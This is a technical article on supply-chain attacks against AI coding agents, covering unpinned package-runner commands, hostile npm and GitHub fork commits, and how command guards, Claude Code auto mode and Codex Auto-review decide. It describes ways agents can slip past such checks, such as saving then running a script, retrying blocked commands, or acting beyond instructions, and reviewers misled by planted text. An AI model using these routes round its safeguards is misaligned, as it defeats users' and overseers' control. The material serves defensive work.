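Monthly pin updates are much less safe when a malicious release stays available longer. If a release like postmark-mcp 1.0.16 stays up for eight days, anyone who starts the unpinned tool daily will run it, and someone who updates their pin every 30 days has an 8 in 30 chance, or about 27%, of picking it up. The 0.4% figure depends on somebody else finding the attack within hours.

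The figures are also for one machine. If a company has 100 developers who each update their own pin every 30 days, at unrelated times, the chance that at least one of them picks up the three-hour release is about 34%. If the company instead makes one update through a shared lockfile, the chance stays at 0.4%, but a bad update then reaches all 100 machines. An attacker may need only one stolen key, which is an argument for the shared lockfile.

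Caching and dependencies also change the result. The next table compares a hostile release of the tool with a hostile release of one of its dependencies, each available for three hours. The tool accepts any recent version of the dependency and starts every four hours. Its author publishes a new release every 14 days.

| Setup | Hostile release of the tool | Hostile release of a dependency |
|---|---|---|
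| npx, no version, empty cache at every start | 75% | 75% |
| npx, no version, cache kept | 75% | About 0.9% |
| npx, exact version changed every 30 days, empty cache at every start | About 0.4% | 75% |
| npx, exact version changed every 30 days, cache kept | About 0.4% | About 0.4% |
| Complete lockfile updated every 30 days | About 0.4% | About 0.4% |

The 0.9% in the second row is 3 hours out of 14 days, because npx resolves the dependencies again only when the tool has changed. The third row describes an agent that runs a tool pinned to an exact version in a fresh container each time. Pinning the tool's version gives no benefit against an attack like the one on axios, while a complete lockfile lowers the chance from 75% to 0.4%.

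With bunx, which checks for new releases once a day, a tool that starts every four hours has a 12.5% chance of picking up the hostile release instead of 75%. But if the daily check falls within those three hours, the machine keeps running the hostile copy until the next check, long after the registry has removed it. The extra running time makes little difference if the program steals keys in its first minute, but a program that copies each email as the agent sends it can keep doing so for another day.

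A monthly pin update that picks up the hostile version can keep it in use for 30 days in the same way.

### What incident reports cannot show

All of these cases are attacks that somebody noticed, and some attacks are much easier to notice than others. StepSecurity found the axios attack through the network connections the malware made, and an install script that launches an unknown program is an obvious thing for a scanner to look for. The Injective malware had no install script and ran only when a program used the library's wallet functions. Koi's software flagged postmark-mcp because version 1.0.16 behaved differently from 1.0.15. A server that had copied emails since version 1.0.0 would have shown no such change. The short detection times in 2026 are therefore weak evidence of how long a quieter attack could last, and nobody knows how many quieter attacks there have been.

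Incident reports also mostly leave out users who avoided harm, such as those whose machines stayed on axios 1.14.0 on 31 March. To measure how much pinning helps, a researcher would need to know how many machines tried to install a package during an attack, how each one specified the version, and which of them ran the hostile code. The reports do not provide this, so the case for pinning rests on how the tools select code, not on a comparison of infection rates. Such a comparison would also have to separate the effect of pinning from that of other precautions that teams who pin versions may take.

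Victim counts are weak even for closely studied attacks. For postmark-mcp, Koi started with 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in active use, and treated each of those as an organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. ThaiCERT reports 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared. If that is a total, as it appears to be, 1,500 was an unusually busy week. Many of the downloads may also have come from scanners and mirrors. Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* repeats the 3,000 to 15,000 as a total instead of a daily figure, and adds that the real number may have been smaller.

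Download counts also overstate the harm when the malware does not work. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages*, an advisory on a worm that spread from the TanStack packages in May 2026, states that the malicious npm versions of Mistral's SDK referred to a file that did not exist. These versions were on npm for roughly three hours, but nobody who installed them ran the malicious code.

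The axios malware hid its traces, which made infections harder to count. After it ran, it replaced its own package.json with a clean copy listing version 4.2.0. UNU warns that a later search of the installed folder therefore finds nothing suspicious, though Veracode points out that the lockfile still shows 4.2.1. An agent that ran the tool in a disposable container may have left neither the folder nor the lockfile.

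Better estimates of the number of victims can take months. TeamPCP published hostile versions of LiteLLM in March 2026, but the security firm Hudson Rock didn't link a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains until August, according to Help Net Security. A domain in the archive shows that some data connected with that company was stolen, but not how much, or whether the company itself had installed LiteLLM. The number of victims can also grow after the attack ends. In Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat*, the security company CloudSEK warns that stolen credentials can remain usable for weeks or months after a package is gone, and the people harmed may never have installed it.

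## How well guards stop unpinned commands

A guard inspects a command an agent proposes, then allows it, asks a person to approve it, or refuses it. There seem to be no published tests of how often guards stop unpinned package-runner commands, so the main evidence is the guards' rules and documentation.

SafeInstall, a small open-source tool, prompts a person for approval before an agent uses a package runner. Claude Code and Codex can pass commands to a second language model for review, but their published review policies do not mention package runners, unpinned versions or commit hashes. A user can remove most of the protection with one broad rule that approves every command starting with `npx`.

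### How a guard decides

A guard for package runners can work in six steps:

1. It intercepts the command before the shell runs it.
2. It parses the text into separate commands and their arguments. `cd tools && npx -y some-tool` contains two commands, and the guard has to check both.
3. It identifies the runner. Its list needs npx, `npm exec`, pnpm dlx, pnx and bunx, and also `npm create`, which fetches a package and runs it.
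4. It extracts the source and the version. In `npx --package=@company/tool@1.4.2 tool`, the source is `@company/tool`, and the last word only names the command to run.
5. It classifies the reference. `some-tool@1.4.2` is an exact version, but `some-tool@1` is a range that matches any release in the 1 series, and `some-tool@next` is a tag. In a Git address, only a full commit hash counts as fixed.
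6. It allows the command, asks or refuses. If a line contains several commands, the strictest decision applies to the whole line.

The guard should also check whether the project already contains the tool. If it does, `npx some-tool` runs the local copy and downloads nothing, so a warning about an unpinned download would be a false alarm.

A guard should refuse a command when nobody is there to answer its prompt. npx instead proceeds without an answer to its own prompt when no terminal is attached. Claude Code's Manual mode, in which a person approves most actions, is safer in this respect. According to Anthropic, when no user is present, it denies any call that needs approval unless a rule or program has approved it in advance.

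### Four commands and what to do with them

The table applies these steps to four commands, for a team that keeps a list of the releases and commits it has reviewed. None of the tools is installed locally.

| Command | Reference | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `npx -y some-tool` | Registry package, mutable | Refuse, and suggest a reviewed version if there is one |
| `npx -y some-tool@1.4.2` | Registry package, exact version | Allow if the team has reviewed this release, otherwise ask |
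| `npx -y github:owner/some-tool` | Default branch of a repository, mutable | Refuse |
| The same address with `#` and all 40 characters of a commit hash | One commit | Allow if the team has reviewed this commit, otherwise ask |

Refusing the bare name causes little disruption, because the agent can try again with the version that the guard suggests. But the guard should not accept every version number, because the agent could then look up the newest release, add its number and run code that nobody has reviewed. A more lenient guard could look up the newest release, show it to the user and run exactly that version after approval. It would have to rewrite the command to name that version, since the publisher could move the tag while the user was reading the question.

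Approval of an exact version should cover the full package name and the version together. This still leaves the tool's dependencies unpinned, so a stricter guard would allow only a copy that the team had installed from a lockfile.

A plain GitHub address lets anyone who can push to the default branch change the code that runs. npm 12 blocks Git sources by default, but an agent that gets this error may retry with `--allow-git=all`. The guard should evaluate that flag separately because it also allows dependencies to be fetched from Git.

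A full commit hash keeps a repository's code from changing, but the user may never have heard of the repository. If a planted instruction names the attacker's repository at a full hash, the command will pass the fifth step. Only the user can say whether they meant to use that repository.

A useful question would show that person the owner and repository, where the agent found the address, and whether the commit is on the project's main branch or only in a fork, because the 40-character hash will not help them decide. Once the team has reviewed the commit, its dependencies and its build scripts, the guard can store the full address and stop asking about it.

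### Why parsing works better than matching text

The simplest guard searches the command's text for a word such as `npx`. It would block `git commit -m "Explain npx some-tool"`, which runs no package, and could miss a runner command with unusual spacing or quotation marks. A guard can instead use a parser to convert the text into a syntax tree, which separates program names from arguments, quoted text and operators, and then check which program would run.

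*Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a guard of this kind from KTH Royal Institute of Technology. The guard is a hook, a script that Claude Code runs before each shell command. It writes the proposed command to a temporary file and checks the file with Semgrep, a program that searches code by its structure. Semgrep searches for a pipeline that passes the output of curl or wget, two download programs, directly to one of ten shells. If Semgrep finds one, the hook blocks the command and returns a message with instructions to download the script, inspect it and only then run it.

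Monperrus tested the hook on seven commands. It blocked all five that piped a download into a shell, although they used different download programs, shells and options, so one structural pattern can cover several ways of writing the same kind of command. It allowed the other two, one that saved a script to a file and one that printed "hello". The test doesn't measure how often the hook would miss an unusual command or block a harmless one in daily work, because it used only seven commands, all chosen by the hook's author.

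The hook targets scripts piped into a shell, not package runners. It would allow `npx -y some-tool`, which contains neither curl nor wget. A rule for runners would also have to check the package reference, since `npx -y some-tool` and `npx -y some-tool@1.4.2` differ only there.

Monperrus acknowledges that an agent can get around the hook by saving a script with one command and running it with the next. The script is then at least on disk, where the agent or the developer can read it, but it is still untrusted code from the internet.

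A guard also needs to fail safely. KTH's hook blocks the command if Semgrep is missing. But if jq, the program that extracts the command from Claude Code's message, is missing, the hook receives empty text and allows the command. Claude Code's own parser is stricter. According to Anthropic, it prompts the user about any command it can only partly analyse and any command longer than 10,000 characters.

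### How SafeInstall handles package runners

SafeInstall checks package installations against a policy before they run, and its guard applies this check to coding agents' commands. According to a July 2026 security advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *SafeInstall agent guard shell parsing can miss raw package execution*, the guard sends "registry runners" to an approval step, where a person decides whether the package may run.

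SafeInstall would therefore probably ask about both `npx -y some-tool` and `npx -y some-tool@1.4.2`, since the advisory mentions no exception for exact versions. A copy of the maintainer's announcement on HN Showcase says SafeInstall also blocks installations from Git by default, and it mentions no exception for a full commit hash. This behavior is stricter than the decisions in the table above, and it would interrupt a developer even for a release the team had already reviewed.

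Versions of the guard up to 0.10.1 failed to recognise some package-manager and runner commands written in less common ways, so an agent could run them without any decision from the guard. The maintainer found the flaw while testing the parser and fixed it in version 0.10.2, which also refuses certain ambiguous commands.

The maintainer reports that 0.10.2 passed 626 tests and a run of one million generated commands without an invariant violation. An invariant is a property that must hold for every input, for example that no runner command gets through without a decision. If the million commands were independent random samples, the failure rate for commands of that kind would be below about three in a million, with 95% confidence. This bound does not cover kinds of command that the generator cannot produce, which an attacker could still use. There is no outside test to compare with the maintainer's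 figures.

### Commands that never reach the guard

A hook like KTH's checks only the commands that the agent sends to its shell tool. When an agent application starts an MCP server, the application itself runs the command in the configuration file, bypassing the hook. Even a perfect parser would therefore not stop an `npx -y some-tool` line that a user had pasted into the settings.

Scripts in a project can hide a runner in the same way. Lupin & Holmes found its first unclaimed npx name in a script inside a package.json file. An agent would start such a script with a command like `npm run build`, in which the guard would find no runner. A program the agent has already started can also call npx.

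A guard can close part of this gap by also classifying the commands in the MCP configuration and the package.json scripts. It should do the same when an agent edits those files, because adding an MCP server sets its command to run at every later start.

### Why approving a runner approves every package

Many guards let users permanently approve a kind of command. In Claude Code, the rule `Bash(git log *)` approves every command that starts with `git log`. Whatever text replaces the asterisk, the command still runs git and only shows the project's history. With npx, the text after the runner's name determines which program runs, so `Bash(npx *)` approves every package on the registry, including any published later, and every Git source that npm's settings allow.

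Anthropic warns about this in its documentation and lists npx among the tools that run their arguments as commands. It recommends a separate rule for each inner command, with both the runner and the command written out. Small differences in such a rule matter, as the table shows.

| Allow rule in Claude Code | What it approves |
|---|---|
| `Bash(npx *)` | Everything that npx can fetch |
| `Bash(npx -y some-tool*)` | Every version of some-tool, and other packages such as `some-tool-extra` |
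| `Bash(npx -y some-tool *)` | Whichever release the bare name selects, with any arguments |
| `Bash(npx -y some-tool@1.4.2 *)` | One release of some-tool, with any arguments |

The last rule works because npx passes everything after the package name to the tool. A rule for `npm exec` also needs a double hyphen before the package name, as in `Bash(npm exec -- some-tool@1.4.2 *)`, or a later `--package` flag could select a different package.

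Codex has similar rules but compares whole words from the start of the command. Describing its own use of Codex, OpenAI (2026) gives the example of a rule that allows `gh pr view` and `gh pr list`, which only read information from GitHub. The equivalent for a package runner would be `["npx", "-y", "some-tool@1.4.2"]`, while `["npx"]` would approve every `npx` command. If the user permanently approves a command when Codex asks about it, Codex saves a rule that also applies in later sessions, according to OpenAI's *Execpolicy quickstart* (2025).

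Rules that forbid a command don't always stop the program from running. A Claude Code rule that denies `npx *` blocks the usual form of the command, but Anthropic cautions that the rule does not match if the agent starts the same program another way. Anthropic recommends a sandbox for limits that must hold however the command is written.

### Codex Auto-review

A rule always gives the same result for the same text, but it ignores the reason for running the command. A language-model reviewer can check whether the user asked for the package, or whether an agent is about to run a script it has just downloaded, but its answers can vary and hostile text may mislead it.

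OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex runs commands in a sandbox that has no network access by default. If an npx command has to download a package, Codex must therefore request permission to run it outside the sandbox. A person normally approves or denies the request. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a separate Codex agent decides instead when Auto-review is on, after reading the request and a shortened record of the session.

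Auto-review does not check anything the sandbox already permits. A tool already in the project can run without review, and a fresh download can too if the user has given the sandbox network access and let it write to npm's cache.

OpenAI's documentation names four main targets for Auto-review: sending out private data, searching for credentials, weakening security and causing irreversible damage. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) has a longer list, which includes "running untrusted code". Neither list mentions package runners, versions or commit hashes.

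An early version of the reviewer's instructions, from April 2026 or before, did not mention them either. OpenAI told the reviewer to find out what data a network action would send before rating it as high risk, and gave retrying a blocked command as an example of low risk. An npx command sends almost no data, and it is often a retry of a command that failed for lack of network access. A reviewer with these instructions could easily approve it, although the danger is in the code it downloads. OpenAI may have changed the instructions since. It keeps the current policy in Codex's public repository and lets companies add their own rules.

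Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 99.3% of prompt-injection cases and 90.3% of cases in which an agent exceeded its task. The cases were synthetic and not specific to package runners. In attack tests, they also found that Auto-review could be misled into approving commands, and they do not expect this type of reviewer to provide guarantees.

When Auto-review denies a request, Codex tells the main agent not to try to get the same result another way. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews.

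### Claude Code auto mode

In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews Claude Code's actions in place of the user. In recent versions, new interactive sessions start in this mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen another. Claude Code first applies the user's rules, then approves read-only actions and most edits inside the project, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier.

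According to Anthropic, the classifier by default blocks "downloading and executing code, like `curl | bash`" and allows installing dependencies declared in a project's lockfile or manifest. Running any package through npx for the first time fits the description of downloading and executing code. But the published lists don't mention package runners, and they don't distinguish pinned from unpinned code or a branch from a commit hash. The command `claude auto-mode defaults` prints the full, more detailed rules.

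Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, quotes some of these rules as they stood in March 2026. The exception for declared dependencies did not cover package names the agent had chosen itself, as in `npm install bar`, because of "typosquat and supply-chain risk". Another rule blocked code from external repositories, even after the agent had copied those repositories to the user's disk.

Under these rules, the classifier would probably block all four example commands if the agent had come up with them. It would probably allow any of them if the user had asked for that exact command, because Anthropic lets a specific request override most blocks. So the decision depends mainly on who chose the package, and a version number or commit hash may make no difference. This protects users against an invented or planted name better than a check for version numbers would, but it doesn't protect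 a user who asks for `npx some-tool` on the day somebody publishes a hostile release.

Willison objects that the exception for declared dependencies can let unpinned ones through. In Willison's example, auto mode allowed `pip install -r requirements.txt`, which could have installed the hostile LiteLLM release that appeared the day the article was published. An npm project with version ranges and no lockfile has the same problem.

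The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the results of those commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this keeps hostile text in files and web pages away from the classifier. As a result, the classifier can detect that the user did not mention a package name, but not whether the name came from the project's README, came from an attacker's page or was made up by the model. Codex's reviewer does get the results, so it can trace a name to its source, but hostile text in the results can also reach it.

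A command that matches an allow rule can also bypass the classifier. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends the broadest allow rules, including those for "package-manager run commands", though it is unclear whether these include `Bash(npx *)`. A narrower rule such as `Bash(npx -y some-tool *)` probably stays in effect, so the tool's newest release would run without review. The setting `autoMode.classifyAllShell` suspends all allow rules for shell commands.

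Teams can add rules in plain English, for example that Claude Code must never use npx, pnpm dlx or bunx without an exact version. A rule in the `hard_deny` list applies even if the user asks for the command. The list must include `"$defaults"`, or the new rule replaces the built-in ones. Since a language model interprets the rule, a hook that parses the command would enforce it more consistently.

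### What false alarms cost

When a guard shows too many prompts, people stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic also paid for a study in which 1,053 testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

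Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product it tested, the testers were not working on their own projects, and the study was not about package runners. A hostile package might be harder for people to spot than these commands, because `npx -y some-tool` looks the same whether the release is harmless or hostile.

Bloom Security estimates that close to 350 package installations happen on a developer's machine each month. Not all of them use a runner, but if a strict guard prompted for approval each time, the developer would soon get into the habit of approving without checking.

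Frequent approval requests also lead people to write broad rules. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had allowed every command that starts with `python`. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created an allow rule for shell commands, and most of those rules seem to have been broad enough to allow almost anything. A guard that interrupts people over harmless npx commands could lead them to add `Bash(npx *)`, which would leave them less protected than if the guard asked less often.

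When a model reviews the commands, a false alarm usually costs less, because the agent receives the refusal and tries another way. But false alarms can still far outnumber real ones. In an earlier test by Anthropic, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. As an illustration, suppose that one command in 10,000 is hostile and that the classifier catches 89% of hostile commands:

```
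false alarms per 10,000 commands = 9,999 × 0.004 = about 40
real alarms per 10,000 commands  = 1 × 0.89      = about 0.9
share of alarms that are real    = 0.9 / 40.9    = about 2%
```

A user reviewing the blocked commands would find about 45 harmless ones for each hostile one, and might start approving commands without much thought.

Reducing false alarms can mean missing more dangerous commands. Auto mode applies a quick check, then a slower review of only the actions that check flagged. In Anthropic's test, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the slower review cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

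A rule-based guard for package runners can avoid some of this trade-off because it can recognise reviewed releases exactly. If it allows those releases and local copies automatically, it needs to prompt only for packages, versions or commits that are new to the team.

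## Where trust in pinned code fails

A guard that runs pinned code without asking is only as reliable as the review of that code. In the May 2026 attack on the TanStack packages, for example, the attacker put the name of TanStack's own repository, followed by a full commit hash, into 84 hostile releases, but the commit came from a fork.

Pinned code can also install or download other code, and package managers have had flaws that let attackers bypass lockfiles and script blocking. An old pin keeps known vulnerabilities in place. A forged SHA-1 hash is a much smaller risk than any of these.

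### When the chosen commit is already hostile

A pin fixes a dependency to whatever code it contained when someone chose the pin. Crawley Systems, a small software blog, writes, "The lockfile pins a hash. It does not pin a diff." When a team updates a dependency, the reviewer of the lockfile sees a new version number and digest, but none of the changed code.

The check is to compare the new code with the last version that somebody reviewed:

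```
git diff <reviewed hash> <new hash>
npm diff --diff=some-tool@1.4.2 --diff=some-tool@1.4.3
```

The first command compares two commits in a repository. The second downloads and compares two registry archives, which can contain files that the repository lacks. Each hostile TanStack release added a 2.3-megabyte file of scrambled code and an entry in package.json, so a reviewer would have had good reason to stop.

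Comparing a new release with the pinned version is less useful when the package contains compressed or compiled code, because most of the file may change with every release. The comparison also needs a trusted starting point, so when a team first pins a tool, someone has to read all of its code or decide to rely on its publisher.

Crawley Systems recommends copying dependencies into the project's own repository so that every update appears as a change to the source code. It adds that this achieves nothing if a script imports each new release and nobody reads the changes. Reading them is manageable for an agent with a few small tools, but few teams could read every update to several hundred packages.

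Anyone can set the author name on a commit, so checking the name is no substitute for reading the commit. The TanStack attacker set the author of an early malicious commit to `claude <claude@users.noreply.github.com>`, an invented identity that resembles Anthropic's coding agent. In a project where an agent commits code every day, a reviewer could easily overlook that name.

### How a fork's commit appears under the owner's name

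Anyone can fork a public repository on GitHub. To save space, GitHub keeps the commits and files of a repository and all its forks in one shared store. Each repository has its own branches and tags, but a request for a full commit hash can return any commit in the store.

*Cross-fork object sharing in git (is not a bug)*, an article on a site for Linux kernel developers, explains that if somebody pushes a commit to a fork of the Linux repository, anyone who knows its hash can reach it through the original repository or any other fork. There were about 41,100 other forks. The command `npx github:owner/some-tool#` followed by a full hash can therefore fetch code from a stranger's fork, even though the address names the owner.

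When a commit exists only in a fork, GitHub's website displays a banner that begins "This commit does not belong to any branch on this repository". Eriksen points out in *The Fork Awakens* that package managers don't receive this warning, because they download code through GitHub's API, which doesn't include it. Eriksen proposes a `strict` option that would make the download fail for such commits.

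Some commits of this kind are harmless, such as commits from unmerged pull requests (proposed changes) and commits left over after a developer rewrote a branch. ramimac.me's *Fork Commit Detector* uses "fork commit" for any commit that is on none of the repository's branches, and "imposter commit" for one that somebody uses to pass off code as the project's own. ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy* shows an imposter commit in actions/checkout, GitHub's action for fetching a repository. The commit carries the name of Guillermo Rauch, Vercel's chief executive, who did not write it.

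An attacker still has to get somebody to use the hash. A planted instruction could do that, and so could a pull request presented as a pin update, since one 40-character hash looks much like another. Leon reports in *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub* that commits stay available even after their fork is deleted, and that GitHub intends this.

### How to check that a commit belongs to the project

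A fresh copy of the official repository gives the answer:

```
git clone https://github.com/owner/some-tool
cd some-tool
git branch -r --contains <full hash>
git tag --contains <full hash>
```

An ordinary clone downloads only commits reachable from the repository's own branches and tags. If the commit exists only in a fork, Git reports that there is no such commit. Otherwise, the last two commands list every branch and tag whose history includes it.

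The best result is finding the pinned commit on the main branch or a release branch. Finding it only under a tag is weaker evidence, because an attacker who can move tags, as in the attacks on tj-actions and Trivy, can point one at a commit that was never on a branch. Some projects keep their release commits only on tags, so a guard should ask for confirmation in this case rather than refuse outright.

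zizmor, an open-source checker for GitHub workflows, automates the test. It compares the commit with the repository's branches and tags, and accepts it if it is identical to one of them or an earlier point in its history. A simpler program might only query GitHub for the commit and accept it if GitHub finds it. sisaku-security's *Impostor Commit Rule* explains that this is not enough, because GitHub can find fork commits too.

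If the sisaku-security tool's first request for the list of branches fails, the tool treats the commit as legitimate, so a network error could let an imposter commit through. A guard should ask a person or refuse in that situation.

This check establishes that the commit is part of the project's history but doesn't test whether the code is safe. The hostile Tensorlake commit would have passed because it was on the official main branch.

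### The hostile commit in the TanStack attack

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 hostile versions of 42 TanStack packages, two of each. The maintainers' security advisory, available as OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), confirms that the hostile package.json files contained this entry:

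```json
"optionalDependencies": {
  "@tanstack/setup": "github:tanstack/router#79ac49eedf774dd4b0cfa308722bc463cfe5885c"
}
```

The entry names TanStack's official repository and a full commit hash. But the npm registry had no package called `@tanstack/setup`, and according to the advisory, the commit was in a fork. The attacker did not need write access to TanStack's repository. Likhith and Kennedy (2026), in *Shai-Hulud compromises the @tanstack ecosystem*, also concluded that the commit was in a fork.

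When somebody installed one of these versions, npm did the following:

1. It fetched the attacker's commit through the address of TanStack's repository.
2. It installed the commit's own dependencies, which included the JavaScript runtime Bun.
3. It ran the commit's `prepare` script, which used Bun to start a program that stole access keys.
4. It received a deliberate error from the script and discarded the package. Because the dependency was optional, the rest of the installation continued, and nothing remained in node_modules.

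The pin helped the attacker because it gave every victim the same code, and TanStack's maintainers could not change what the hash selected. A scanner that accepts any full hash would have accepted this one, but the fresh-clone check would have rejected it. The advisory shows that blocking Git dependencies is connected with the TanStack incident, although Crawley Systems, which recommends the measure, says it isn't.

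The attacker's route to publishing also involved a hash that gave no protection. Tanner Linsley, TanStack's lead maintainer, explains it in a review reproduced in traeai's *Postmortem*. A pull request from a fork made one of TanStack's workflows run the attacker's code, which saved altered packages in the project's build cache. The release workflow loaded them nearly eight hours later, and the attacker's code then took a publishing credential from the workflow's memory.

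The release workflow looked up the cached files by a name that included a digest of the lockfile. The digest identified the expected packages, but the workflow did not check that the files saved under that name were those packages. Kennedy instead says that the fork commit itself triggered a workflow that obtained the credential. Linsley's account is more reliable on this point because it follows the project's own logs step by step.

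After the attack, TanStack's maintainers replaced movable references to third-party actions with commit hashes. Linsley describes those references as a separate risk, so pinning them earlier would not have prevented this attack.

Users who stayed on earlier versions avoided the malware, but others had serious losses. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, traced a ransom incident to the attack. The company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the damage was limited to its GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems.

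### Code and instructions that arrive later

A pinned tool can still install any release of a dependency that its version range allows, unless a lockfile fixes the whole tree. A lockfile can also reveal packages from unexpected places. This command lists the addresses of npm packages in a lockfile that did not come from the public registry:

```
grep '"resolved"' package-lock.json | grep -v 'https://registry.npmjs.org/'
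```

An entry with a Git address or an unfamiliar website needs a closer look. If the project uses a private registry, that registry's address should appear too.

Lockfiles don't cover files that a program downloads itself, which legitimate packages commonly do. *Dealing with problematic dependencies in a restricted network environment*, an old article on npm's blog, describes public packages that download files from the internet during installation, so installation fails on machines without access. The TanStack maintainers' list of warning signs includes two addresses on a file-sharing site from which the malware could download a second program. Whoever controlled those files could have replaced them without changing the commit hash.

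A reviewer can use the failure that annoyed npm's customers to test a tool for downloads. The reviewer installs and starts the tool in a disposable container with the network switched off to see what stops working, then switches the network on and records which addresses the tool contacts. This test can miss a download that happens only on a certain date or in response to a certain request, so the reviewer should also search the source for web addresses and for commands that start other programs.

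MCP servers on other people's computers are a harder case. mcp-remote is an npm package that connects an agent application to such a server. A user might start it like this:

```
npx -y mcp-remote@0.1.16 https://tools.example.com/mcp
```

The version number fixes the connecting program, but the server's operator can still change the server's tools, their descriptions and what they do. An agent reads those descriptions as guidance, so a new description can change its behaviour without any new code on the user's machine. An agent application can store a digest of the descriptions and ask the user about any changes, but this won't detect a server that keeps the descriptions and changes what the tools do. A skill that tells an agent to read instructions from a web page has the same problem.

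### PackageGate and the limits of lockfiles

Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm in late 2025, ran its code in install scripts. In response, security teams recommended switching off install scripts and committing lockfiles. Koi found six ways around these measures and named them PackageGate. They affected npm, pnpm, Bun and vlt, a newer package manager built by former npm engineers.

| Package manager | Protection that failed | How an attacker could get around it | Response |
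|---|---|---|---|
| npm | `--ignore-scripts` | A settings file in a Git dependency made npm run another program in place of Git | Closed the report, later added a setting to refuse Git sources |
| pnpm | Script blocking | Git dependencies could run `prepare`, `prepublish` and `prepack` scripts while pnpm fetched them | Fixed |
| pnpm | Lockfile integrity | The lockfile had no hash for archives from ordinary web addresses | Fixed |
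| vlt | Script blocking | A crafted archive could overwrite files elsewhere on the disk, including the Git program | Fixed |
| vlt | Lockfile integrity | The lockfile had no hash for archives from ordinary web addresses | Fixed |
| Bun | List of packages allowed to run scripts | Bun checked a package's name but not its source | Fixed in 1.3.5 |

The missing hashes matter most for pinning. A package can name a web address as the source of a dependency. pnpm and vlt recorded the address in the lockfile but no hash of the file's contents, so the server could send harmless code to a reviewer and hostile code to a build server without any change to the lockfile. Koi says a campaign called PhantomRaven had already used such dependencies to hide malware from scanners, with more than 86,000 downloads.

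Updating the package manager fixes the flaw for new lockfiles. A lockfile created by an older version may still contain entries without a hash, so a team should search for them and regenerate the file. The flaw did not affect registry packages, whose hashes were in the lockfile. Koi still recommends lockfiles.

Bun came with a list of 366 packages, including the build tool esbuild, that could run install scripts without the user's permission. The flaw was that Bun matched packages to this list by name alone. An attacker could name a package esbuild, host it in a Git repository, and make it a dependency of another package, and Bun would run its scripts.

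According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-69264* (2026), pnpm's script flaw affected versions 10.0.0 to 10.25. In *pnpm 10.26*, Kochan announces the fix, which lets a Git dependency run a `prepare` script only if the user has allowed it. The same release added a setting to block transitive dependencies from outside the registry.

npm's response was different. Koi reported its flaw on 26 November 2025, and npm closed the report nine days later, on the grounds that users are responsible for vetting the packages they install. Koi objects that this rule comes from the registry's documentation, although the flaw was in the npm program on the user's machine. It also points out that npm's bug bounty lists code that runs despite `--ignore-scripts` as an area of interest.

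npm's owner gave a fuller answer to the press. According to SecurityWeek, GitHub said that people who install a Git dependency are trusting the entire repository, but that it was working on the issue. That argument is reasonable for somebody who picks a repository and knows what it contains. It's weak for a Git dependency several levels down that the user has never heard of, and weaker still when the address can return a commit from a stranger's fork.

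Koi's statement that npm refused to act is now out of date. In February 2026, GitHub introduced the `--allow-git` setting, citing the attack Koi had reported as the reason. The announcement does not describe any change to how npm treats a hostile settings file when Git sources are allowed, so users who allow them may still be exposed.

### Why npm refuses a pinned commit but accepts a registry package

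npm 12 refuses Git sources, even at a full commit hash, because of what they can do during installation. GitHub explains that attackers prefer code that runs at that stage, because they don't have to wait for somebody to use the package. Git repositories and ordinary web addresses offer ways to run such code even when npm blocks install scripts.

The refusal covers every way of writing a Git address. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) lists the short form `owner/repo` along with the longer ones. It also describes similar settings for remote addresses, local files and local folders.

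npm also scans its registry for malware, can remove a bad release for everyone, and records when each version appeared, which release-age limits need. A commit in a fork has none of these safeguards. According to Linsley's review, every fork that contains the TanStack attacker's commit keeps it available through the official repository's address.

A package in the registry can be just as malicious as one in Git. All 84 malicious TanStack releases were registry packages with ordinary version numbers. npm 12 would have accepted any of them but blocked the Git dependency inside. That would have stopped this malware from starting during installation, but it would not have stopped malware in the packages' normal code.

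A team that has reviewed a commit can satisfy both concerns by building an archive from that commit once, publishing it to a private registry under an exact version, and installing it through a lockfile. The policy can still block Git sources, and npm checks the archive's integrity hash on every machine. The team has to repeat the build for each update and control the dependencies that the build downloads.

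### SHA-1 collisions and commits with two hashes

Cryptographers have broken SHA-1, the function behind most commit hashes, by producing collisions, which are pairs of different files with the same digest. Researchers at Google and the Dutch research institute CWI published one in 2017. In 2020, Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin produced a more flexible kind, in which an attacker can choose different opening content for each file, for tens of thousands of dollars in computing.

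A collision does not let an attacker replace an existing honest commit. The attacker has to create both versions in advance, get the harmless one into a project and past its reviewers, and later deliver the hostile one under the same hash. Replacing a commit that somebody else wrote would require a match for one particular digest:

```
work for the 2017 collision          = about 2^63 SHA-1 computations
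work to match one existing digest    = about 2^160 SHA-1 computations
ratio                                = 2^97, or about 10^29
```

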